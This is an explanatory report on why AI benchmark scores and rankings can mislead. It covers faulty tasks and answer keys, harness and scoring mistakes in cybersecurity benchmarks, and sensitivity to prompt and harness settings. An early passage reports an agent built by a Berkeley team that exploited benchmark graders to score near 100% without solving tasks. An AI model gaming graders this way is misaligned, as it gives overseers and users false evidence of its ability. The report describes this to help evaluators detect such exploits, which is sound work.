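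Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their program, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, found a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety, where graders often have to judge complicated answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% when partial matches are included. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower than 25.7%, unless the program missed enough faults to offset its false alarms.

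A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an agent could get high scores by exploiting the graders. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored about 100% on six of eight prominent benchmarks, 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. This shows that the graders were vulnerable, but an evaluator would have to read the records of what the ranked agents did to find out whether any of them had exploited the graders.

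### When grading errors change the order

Grading errors can lower or raise every score without changing the ranking. Let t be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its correct solutions that the grader rejects, and w the share of its wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The measured score is

score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)w = w + t(1 − r − w)

If r and w are the same for every model, the measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − w. The order stays the same as long as r and w add up to less than 1. Suppose model A truly solves 70% of the tasks and model B solves 60%. With the rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro (r = 0.24 and w = 0.085), A scores 55.8% and B scores 49.0%. A still leads, but by less than 7 points instead of 10, and a smaller lead is harder to tell from luck.

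If the grader instead rejects 35% of A's correct solutions because A names its functions differently from the original developers, A's score falls to 48.1% and B takes first place although it solves fewer tasks. B would also overtake A if the grader kept its original rates for A but accepted more than about 25% of B's wrong solutions.

Some benchmark errors affect all models alike, but others favor particular models, as the `edit_only` task shows. If every model fails a broken task, removing it raises all their scores but can't change their order. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found that safety and predictability improved for nearly all agents on a subset of tasks without grading errors. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that broken tasks aren't the main reason why the leaders on SWE-bench Verified are too close to separate statistically.

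### Scores on a cleaned subset

The most direct test of this reply is to remove the faulty tasks and rank the models again. Wang and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, using an audit that also examined records of agents' attempts. When they removed only tasks with major faults, scores rose by about five points and the top four stayed the same. When they also removed tasks with minor faults, the top three stayed the same, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th.

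On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents' work at the command line, removing the major faults left the top three the same. Removing the minor faults too left the same system in first place, but the second-placed system fell to fifth and the seventh rose to second. So in these two cases, the reply holds for first place but not for the whole ranking.

Some of this movement would happen even if the removed tasks weren't faulty. The two SWE-bench Verified systems that moved eight places were originally only ten tasks apart out of 500, so removing almost any large group of tasks might have reordered them. To check, an evaluator can remove the same number of randomly chosen tasks, rank the models again, and repeat this a thousand times. If removing the faulty tasks moves the models much further than random removals usually do, the faults probably affected the order.

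The choice of tasks to audit can also bias scores recalculated without the faulty tasks. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so removing the 82 faulty ones would mostly remove o3's failures. If a rival model had failed other faulty tasks, those failures would still count against it. Auditors should check every task or a random sample, and decide which are faulty before they see how each model did.

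Removing tasks is also a poor fix for weak tests, because a fair task can still have tests that accept one model's wrong solution. It is better to keep such a task, add stronger tests, and regrade every model's solutions.

Outsiders can't do any of this without knowing which tasks are faulty. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdicts on individual tasks. He proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard, which would include a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks, published beside the original score.

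## Finding errors in how the test was run and scored

A grader can only mark what the harness passes to it. If the harness cuts a reply off too early, sends a request that the model's server rejects, or extracts the wrong answer letter from the reply, the score is no evidence about the model, even if the answer key is perfect. These faults are plain mistakes, and a competent evaluator who read the replies would reject the score.

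Berriche and colleagues looked for such mistakes in their September 2026 audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They ran ten models: two commercial ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialized in security. They identified 15 kinds of failure and checked every benchmark for each kind. They found problems in 34 of the 120 combinations of benchmark and failure, with at least two in every benchmark.

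Evaluators often have to guess how to run a benchmark, which makes mistakes likely. One team listed nine settings, such as the prompt template and the maximum reply length, for each of eight benchmarks. The documentation left out 36 of these 72 settings, and in eight more cases it did not match the released code or examples.

### Replies without an answer

RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight, has 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its harness stops a model's output at the first line break, which works for a model that replies "B" and then keeps writing. But Qwen3.6 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break came in the middle of that reasoning. The harness therefore received no answers, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish writing and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer, its score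 rose to 85.9%. None of the other nine models had this problem.

A length limit similarly lowered GPT-5.4's score on SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 questions. SecEval limits replies to five tokens, enough for a few letters. The server that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any request for fewer than 16 tokens, so it returned an error message for every question. The evaluation code saved these messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D. A few letters happened to match the key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

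The wording of a prompt can also lower a model's score. CyberMetric's prompt ends by telling the model to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models often failed to do this. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Nemotron returned nothing on 401. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 questions, and Primus-Merged continued the instructions instead of answering on 343. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. When a clearer instruction replaced the placeholder, all four models gave usable answers. Gemma-4's score rose from 4.0% to 95.2%, though the harness used for the second score also changed some other settings.

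The CyberMetric paper specifies that the software should pick each next word partly at random, but the released code leaves this setting at its default, which in effect always picks the most probable word. Switching to the documented setting raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%, even with the faulty prompt, mainly because more of its answers followed the required format.

### Answers misread, dropped or sorted backwards

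Even when a reply contains an answer, the harness may fail to find it. RedSage-Bench's code scores each reply under three rules, and its makers never named one as official. One rule requires the reply to match the correct letter exactly, and another requires only that the reply begin with it. Primus-Merged usually gave a letter and then explained it, so the same replies scored 0.3% under the first rule and 80.0% under the second. The median gap between these two rules was 1.3 points across the ten models, but four models lost more than 20 points under the stricter one.

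A rule for finding answers can also conflict with the prompt. One CTI-Bench task asks for a severity rating of a software flaw, written as a standard string of codes on the last line. The released scoring code takes the last such string anywhere in the reply. Berriche and colleagues applied this rule and one that reads only the last line to the same replies. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found a rating. For Primus-Merged, the figure was 96.5%, because the model tended to give its rating and then continue with unrelated text.

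A scoring error can come from an extractor the auditors wrote themselves. SECURE was released without an answer extractor, so the audit team wrote one. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options, and the extractor took the "A" at the top of the list as its answer. The model scored 48 points below its peers, but a more careful extractor might have made the gap smaller.

A model's score also depends on whether unreadable replies count toward the total. In another CTI-Bench task, models match 1,000 descriptions of security flaws to a public catalog of weakness types. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, both correct. The released code leaves unreadable replies out of the total, so it reports 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a fair measure of the model, which scored 70.9% once the team had also repaired the way it was prompted and run. Three of the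 eight benchmarks dropped unreadable replies in at least part of their scoring. On AthenaBench's severity task, dropping them raised the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points compared with counting each unreadable reply as the largest possible error.

Finally, an evaluator can sort a column the wrong way round. CTI-Bench scores severity ratings by their mean absolute deviation D, the average distance between the model's severity score and the correct one, so lower is better. AthenaBench turns the same quantity into a percentage, where higher is better:

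score = 100 × max( 0, 1 − D / 7.7 )

On CTI-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest deviation (0.80) and Primus-Merged the largest (1.67). Sorting these scores from high to low, as for most benchmarks, would put the worst model first and the best one last. AthenaBench's formula would turn the deviations into 89.6 and 78.3, which sort correctly from high to low. All ten models rank differently on severity in the two benchmarks, by up to five places. Berriche and colleagues attribute this to the mismatched metrics, but differences in the benchmarks' questions and extraction rules probably account for some of it.

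### Re-scoring and re-generation

To find which step caused a bad score, the auditors used two tests. In re-scoring, they kept a model's existing replies and changed one later step, such as the extractor or the rule for unreadable replies. Since the replies are identical, any change in the score must come from that step. Re-scoring takes almost no compute, and anyone with the saved replies can repeat it.

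In re-generation, the team changed one earlier setting, such as the prompt, stop rule or length limit, and ran the model again on the same questions. This shows how the setting affects what the model writes. It is less exact than re-scoring because a model may word its replies differently on a second run even with the same settings. The team reduced this variation by having the software pick the most probable word each time, except when testing random choice itself.

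Re-scoring is the natural first step, but it can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, as with Qwen3.6's empty replies. In a few cases the team could not isolate a setting, so it compared the affected model with the median of its unaffected peers. The 48-point gap on SECURE is one such estimate. It is weaker evidence, since part of the gap might come from the model being worse than its peers.

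The auditors also used saved replies to test whether the rankings had changed because the models wrote different replies or because the harness extracted answers from them differently. They first used the same simple extractor to rank the models on the old and the new replies. They then ranked the models on the new replies again, with an AI judge in place of the extractor. On AthenaBench, Spearman's ρ between rankings was 0.34 when only the replies changed and 0.99 when only the extraction method changed, so nearly all the movement came from the replies. The replies mattered more on five of the eight benchmarks, but the extraction method mattered more on SECURE (0.80 and 0.58). Extracting answers from the old replies more accurately would therefore have only partly corrected most of the rankings.

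### Ten models under one harness

Berriche and colleagues then built a standard harness. It kept the questions and answer keys but made the nine settings consistent wherever a benchmark's purpose allowed. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge, finding the answer in each reply and marking it.

Much of the apparent difference between models disappeared. On CyberMetric, scores had ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%, but under the standard harness they ranged from 85.2% to 96.2%. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The correlation between old and new rankings (Spearman's ρ) was highest on CyberMetric, at 0.73. It was 0.03 on SecEval, so the old order was no guide to the new one, and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions. Specialized security models had held the top three places on MMLU-CS, but the best of them came sixth under the standard harness, so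 the original ranking gave security teams little reason to choose a specialized model.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, at the top of the table, kept their places on five of the eight benchmarks, so most of the changes in rank were among the open models.

The count of nine models is probably too low, because it seems to leave out the two most severe faults. The audit lists no change of rank for GPT-5.4 on SecEval, which is possible only if its "original" score was already the repaired 81.4%. Starting from the 0.3% that the released settings produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Similarly, the audit lists Qwen3.6 as rising one place on RedSage-Bench, but starting from its score of 0.0%, it would have risen from tenth to third.

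To check whether the choice of questions could explain the movement by chance, the team redrew the questions at random 5,000 times and reranked the models each time. Each of the 35 shifts of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. This check doesn't measure variation between runs, because the team ran each model only once under the standard harness.

GPT-5.4 marked a contest in which it also took part, which may look suspicious. Sonnet 4.6 therefore re-marked the replies of the nine models other than itself on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of about 437,500 verdicts, and GPT-5.4 still came first under Sonnet's marking.

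A standard harness is only one of several that an evaluator could defend. Primus-Nemotron's score on MMLU-CS fell from 87% to 76% under it, so the model lost its lead partly because its own score dropped, not only because other models recovered lost answers. The team names four of its own choices on which reasonable evaluators could differ, including how to count unreadable replies. The rank changes therefore reflect both corrected mistakes and settings that have no single right answer.

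### When the models disagree with the key

The auditors also checked the answer keys, using the models to decide where to look. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer had chosen the same answer and it differed from the key. This produced 1,140 flags, 795 of them on AthenaBench. GPT-5.4 then searched official vulnerability databases and other authoritative sources to check 998 of the flagged questions. It found that:

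- the key was wrong and the models' answer was right on 238 questions (23.8%);
- the key was right on 653 (65.4%);
- both were wrong on 16;
- the evidence was unclear on 91.

One question with a confirmed error in its answer key asks for the total length of an internet packet with 20 bytes of header and 32 bytes of content. The correct answer is 52, but the key lists 60.

The team checked only questions on which the models had disagreed with the key, so 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks. The 238 errors are about 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but that isn't an estimate of the overall rate either, because the filter would have missed errors that the models shared with the key and errors on which the models split. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and confirmed 46. When the models outvoted the key, the key was still right about two times in three, so agreement among models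 is poor evidence by itself.

A bug can spoil this kind of check without leaving an obvious trace. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which audits tests for models that read images, reports that its own software had been filling in answers from the key where it should have used the models' answers. With the bug, the audit found only 12 questions on which the models unanimously disagreed with the key, and after the fix it found 134.

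### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the cybersecurity audit, changing a setting usually showed whether the model or the test was at fault. A well-known dispute from 2025 was harder to resolve. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A program checked every move the models wrote down. Beyond a certain size, accuracy on each puzzle fell to almost zero, and the team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

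Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Its most damaging point concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple's paper gave a capacity of three for larger puzzles, so the scoring program would have marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

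Apple may not have run those puzzles with a three-person boat. Readers of *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critical blog post whose author had reproduced some of Apple's results, noticed that the paper's appendix could be read as allowing a larger boat. The post's author agreed that the puzzles would then have been solvable. The exact prompts from those runs would show which boat size Apple used. In its revised paper, Apple dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and pointed out that models mostly failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

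Lawsen also argued that the models could not produce enough text to write out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. He estimated about ten tokens per move. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and most models had already failed at that size. Lawsen conceded in a corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit, and argued that the models were stopping early to save space. Apple's revised paper reports that with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move at around move 40. Saving space would not by itself explain such an error. Apple also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit was a concern.

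Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. This shows that they knew the method. Apple's team had found that giving models the method in the prompt didn't help them carry it out. These results are compatible, because a model can know a procedure without being able to write out hundreds of its steps correctly. Much of the disagreement was about which of these abilities counts as reasoning.

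Later experiments supported each side on one puzzle. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. They also split the Tower of Hanoi into short stretches to keep each reply short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens, which no model exhausted, and also concluded that length limits were not the main cause of failure. So any failures on impossible river crossings were due to a flaw in the test, but the failures at eight disks were due to limitations of the models of that time.

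According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that his comment was a joke full of errors and that he never meant it as a real rebuttal. This doesn't affect the objection about impossible puzzles, which rests on a mathematical result that anyone can check.

### Telling a pipeline fault from a model's failure

The quickest check is the invalid-response rate, the share of items on which the harness found no readable answer. If u is this rate and c is the share of all items marked correct, recovering the missing answers would give the model a score between c and c + u. For Gemma-4 on the weakness-matching task, that range is 0.2% to 100%, so the score contains almost no information.

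The same range shows whether unreadable replies could overturn a lead. Suppose model A has 72% correct and 1% unreadable, while model B has 65% correct and 10% unreadable. B's score could be as high as 75%, so B might be ahead of A. If only 2% of B's replies were unreadable, its score could be at most 67%, and A would stay ahead. This calculation assumes that the harness read the other replies correctly, but it misread Primus-Merged's output when it took an "A" from the model's list of options as the answer.

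Unreadable replies often explain why two scoring methods disagree. The image-model audit scored the same replies twice, once with an AI judge and once by matching letters. The two methods agreed on every item for two open models. They disagreed only on GPT-5-nano, which gave unreadable answers on 10% of items.

A large gap between a model's score and those of similar models is another warning sign, especially if the score is below chance. Random guesses on four-option questions get about 25%, so Foundation-Sec's 1.0% on CyberMetric suggests that its answers were not reaching the grader. Comparing a model's results on related tests can also reveal errors. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on RedSage-Bench but 92.2% on CyberMetric, a difference that no ordinary weakness in security knowledge would explain. An implausibly high score, such as Gemma-4's 100%, is also suspect.

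The strongest sign of an error in the test is a jump in score after the evaluator changes one setting that could not have helped the model with the questions. For example, removing a rule about line breaks doesn't help a model answer security questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt might help, so a jump after that change doesn't prove that the original test was broken. The cause of a jump is also unclear if the evaluator changes several settings at once.

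Some missing answers are the model's fault. On one CTI-Bench question, Llama-3.3 first named the correct weakness, then repeatedly contradicted itself and never settled on an answer, although the instruction was clear and it had enough room to respond. Berriche and colleagues' judge marked the reply wrong even though the right answer appeared in it.

Evaluators should read a sample of replies from any model with a surprising score, and read another sample after fixing any fault. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes several faults in its own code for checking benchmarks, including one its authors introduced while fixing the others. They noticed that one only because they inspected the detailed results after rerunning the test.

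### When following the format is part of the job

Defenders of a strict harness can argue that a model should follow instructions, because one that ignores the required format in the test would also fail in a product that depends on that format. For example, if a company's software reads a severity rating from the last line of each reply, it can't use a correct rating that appears in the middle of a paragraph.

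This argument holds if the real use needs the format, the prompt states it clearly, and the model has a fair chance to comply. It doesn't justify RedSage-Bench's stop rule or SecEval's length limit, because Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 couldn't have answered even if they had followed every instruction. The argument is weak for CyberMetric's "X", which four models misunderstood, and stronger for the CTI-Bench prompt that asked for a rating on the last line, though the released extractor didn't enforce that instruction.

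The problem with SecEval is less clear-cut, because its general instruction asks for the correct "answers" but the wording of some questions suggests that only one option is right. On 927 questions with several correct options, eight of the models each gave a single letter between 10.1% and 33.0% of the time. These responses got no credit, even when the letter was one of the correct ones. A careful reader would have followed the general instruction, but the questions should not have conflicted with it.

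Berriche and colleagues reviewed the purpose of all eight benchmarks and found that none was designed to test formatting. A strict score on these benchmarks therefore mixes security knowledge with formatting skill. An evaluator who cares about both can publish the share of questions the model answered correctly in any readable form and, separately, the share of replies that followed the required format. A buyer whose software can't handle a stray sentence can then reject a model for its formatting without concluding that it has no security knowledge.

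## Settings that evaluators may reasonably choose differently

A harness can be free of mistakes and still depend on choices that have no single right answer. A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the answer key, but it usually leaves the evaluator to decide how to label and order the options and how to determine which option the model picked. Two careful evaluators can therefore publish different rankings because they made these choices differently.

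On a multiple-choice question, a harness can read the model's choice from its written reply, a method called generation. It can instead use likelihood scoring, which calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable option as the answer. Evaluators generally use generation for chat models, but likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation software.

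### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured the effect of such choices with a "fragility grid". Twelve models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Parupudi tested each model in 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote its answer. The other two used likelihood scoring with slightly different prompts. The reference configuration used letter labels, the original option order and written answers.

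Scores moved by tens of points. The model gemma4-31b, which led the reference ranking with 88%, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Even the steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, had a range of 18.5 points. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the others averaged 0.42, so a typical change of settings reversed about 29% of the pairs of models. Four models came first at least once:

| Model | Reference score | Lowest to highest score | First places | Lead in items |
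|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6–88.6% | 16 | 7 to 240 (median 181.5) |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9–80.4% | 8 | 10 to 292 (median 98.5) |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0–83.2% | 1 | 1 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6–66.1% | 1 | 3 |

Which of the two main winners came first depended on the prompt format. In two of the three formats with letter labels, gemma4-31b won under every option order, while qwen3-14b won under every order with digit labels. They split the third letter format four to two, with leads of 7 to 27 items.

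The other two winners each came first in one of the likelihood configurations, by margins too small to be meaningful. When Parupudi left out the TruthfulQA questions, mixtral-8x7b no longer came first. The larger change under likelihood scoring is harder to dismiss, because the models ranked second and eleventh in the reference configuration moved ahead of all the others, and gemma4-31b fell to ninth in one likelihood configuration and tenth in the other.

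The number of wins also depends on how the grid was built. Three of the four formats for written answers used letters, which suited gemma4-31b. With two letter formats and two digit formats, the wins would have been split more evenly, so 16 wins out of 26 is not the probability that gemma4-31b is the best model.

Some of the configurations may also be less defensible than they look. No model scored above 63% with digit labels, although ten scored 64% or more in the reference configuration. Relabelling the options is unlikely to have made the questions that much harder. The harness stopped each reply after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no label. The reference prompt ended "Answer with the letter only", but the digit prompt ended "Answer (1-4)", so more models may have started a sentence and been cut off before giving a label. Parupudi released counts of unreadable replies, but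 the analysis doesn't separate these replies from wrong answers. Part of the effect may therefore come from the kind of fault that Berriche and colleagues repaired in their cybersecurity benchmarks.

### The tie on stable items

Parupudi also makes a stronger claim, that the items on which models give stable answers don't support the order of neighboring models. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. For each pair of neighbors in the reference ranking, between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 items were stable for both models. On those items, five of the 11 pairs had identical results and four differed on one item. In the last two pairs, each model beat the other on the same number of items. For the ten pairs that weren't tied on the whole benchmark, the items that weren't stable for both models accounted for an average of 95.7% of the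 gap.

Much of this result follows from the definition. Those ten pairs had an average of 154 items that were stable for both models, or 4.2% of the benchmark. If each gap had been spread evenly over all the items, the other 95.8% of items would have accounted for about 95.8% of it, almost exactly the figure in the paper. In the top pair, gemma4-31b led by 176 items, but only 75 items were stable for both models, so stable items could account for at most 43% of its lead.

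Adding up the items from all ten pairs gives a more lopsided result, in which stable items account for only 0.3% of the combined gap. The definition of a stable item also helps explain this, because such an item can separate two models only if one gets it right in all 26 configurations and the other gets it wrong in all 26. If model A answers an item correctly in 25 configurations and model B in one, the item is strong evidence for A, but it counts as sensitive for both models and is left out of the comparison. Most of the remaining items are so easy that both models always get them right, or so hard that both always get them wrong.

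Counting how often the order of two models reverses is more informative. Sensitive items accounted for all of qwen3-32b's lead over qwen3-4b, but that order is well supported because qwen3-4b scored higher in only one of the 26 configurations. In contrast, gemma4-12b ranked just above qwen3-14b in the reference configuration but scored lower in 21 of the others.

### Newer models and agents

Parupudi doesn't claim that frontier models show effects this large, and the test differs from how people use these models. It allowed only eight tokens per reply, so a model had no room to reason before answering.

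Letting models write their answers and marking those answers properly removes much of the sensitivity to prompt format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt formats on six benchmarks. With likelihood scoring on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge marked written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average Spearman's ρ between rankings of the four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

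An AI judge isn't always necessary for stable rankings. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognized equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Rankings can also remain unstable with a judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using a judge raised ρ for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people marked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, the answers to 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong under at least one of the 12 prompts.

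For an agent, the harness also supplies the tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see, so it can affect the result in more ways. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a product of the model's developer, Anthropic. Adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical harness reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

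Agents' scores also vary between identical runs, which makes comparisons like these hard to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed four fewer of 15 customer-service tasks after a change of harness, but chance variation in a single run was about two tasks.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the variation between repeated runs. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Four of the models also attempted most of the remaining tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons between harnesses on those tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

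Some of the other comparisons showed large differences. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

These differences had little effect on the order of models whose scores were far apart. The four models on the larger set kept the same order in all three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 always came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B always came last, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved between second and fourth place. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in three harness settings on AI research tasks. A different harness is therefore most likely to change the order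 of agents whose scores are only a few points apart.

### Why shortened benchmarks keep sensitive items

Methods for shortening a benchmark often favor items with high discrimination, which strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. These items also tend to be sensitive to settings, because they are near the limit of what some models can do, where a small change in the prompt can change whether the answer is correct. Items that every model gets right in every configuration are stable, but they give no information about which model is better.

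In the fragility grid, more discriminating items tended to be more sensitive to the settings, though the correlation was modest (0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation between items). Among the 100 most discriminating items, the average item's result changed with the settings for 96% of the models, compared with 85% across the whole benchmark. A method that picks the most discriminating items will therefore select a disproportionate share of sensitive ones.

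Most of the extra instability in the shortened versions came from having fewer items. With all 3,679 items, four models won at least one configuration. An average of 5.1 models did so with 100 random items, and an average of 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items. The last figure is uncertain because many items were equally discriminating, so tie-breaking decided 64 of the 100 places. Between four and seven models won, depending on how the ties were broken. Parupudi therefore recommends testing a shortened benchmark under several configurations before relying on it.

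### Choosing a setup by its reliability

If two setups rank models differently, an evaluator needs a reason to prefer one setup. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons by testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on text in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested 11 versions of each model, saved at different stages of training. Across 80 tasks, they varied eight aspects of the setup, including the number of worked examples in the prompt and the method of combining scores.

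Two setups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, differing on 12 of the 15 pairs (Kendall's tau = −0.6). The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets to choose one for a large model, so here the setup would have determined the choice. The two setups differed in five settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the reversal.

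The team judged each setup by three measures:

- Monotonicity is how steadily scores rise during training. It is the correlation (Spearman's ρ) between a model's training progress and its score, averaged over the models.
- Non-randomness is how far the best model is above chance: its final score minus the score for random guessing, divided by the noise. The noise is the typical standard deviation of a model's score over its last five saved versions.
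- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive stages of training, leaving out the early part.

For the small models, the best way to score an answer was to record the probability the model gave to the correct option. This did better than the alternatives in 93% of comparisons, while marking answers right or wrong did better in 6%. Five worked examples usually beat none, and several prompt wordings beat one. Small models also gave clearer results when the prompt didn't list the options, probably because they hadn't yet learned to answer with a letter.

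Some of these preferences weakened in three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Marking answers right or wrong did better in 37% of comparisons with these models, and listing lettered options did better in 38%, up from 20%. The correlation between a setup's overall quality for small models and for larger ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the language. Qian and colleagues treat these changes as suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

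A setup can do well on all three measures and still lack construct validity. The measures also require checkpoints saved during training, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is more hopeful about rankings than about scores. For the image classifiers of the 2010s, accuracy changed from one dataset to another, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matched those on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

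Hardt argues that this stability doesn't automatically extend to language models, because developers train them on different mixtures of web text. One model may have been trained on material much like the test while another has not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed correcting for this by training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks with and without extra training. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of each model on the benchmark's own training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and kept the test questions apart. The training raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from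 about 76% to 88% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The extra training might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text before the extra training. For models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, rankings on this measure closely matched the later rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. That suggests the extra training revealed existing differences. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker for the kind of model most people use.

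The choice of benchmarks may have improved the result. The team left out six benchmarks on which the extra training had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, and some providers of commercial models don't easily allow this kind of training. Many newer benchmarks also lack training questions, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement from a method that doesn't need them.

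Ranking models after equal preparation shows which would be best once adapted to a task. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but one that will use a model as supplied still needs an ordinary test. The experiment used one standard harness, so it doesn't show whether equal preparation would stop prompt formats from changing the winner. It might help, since the extra training would also teach every model the expected answer format.

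### Running a small grid

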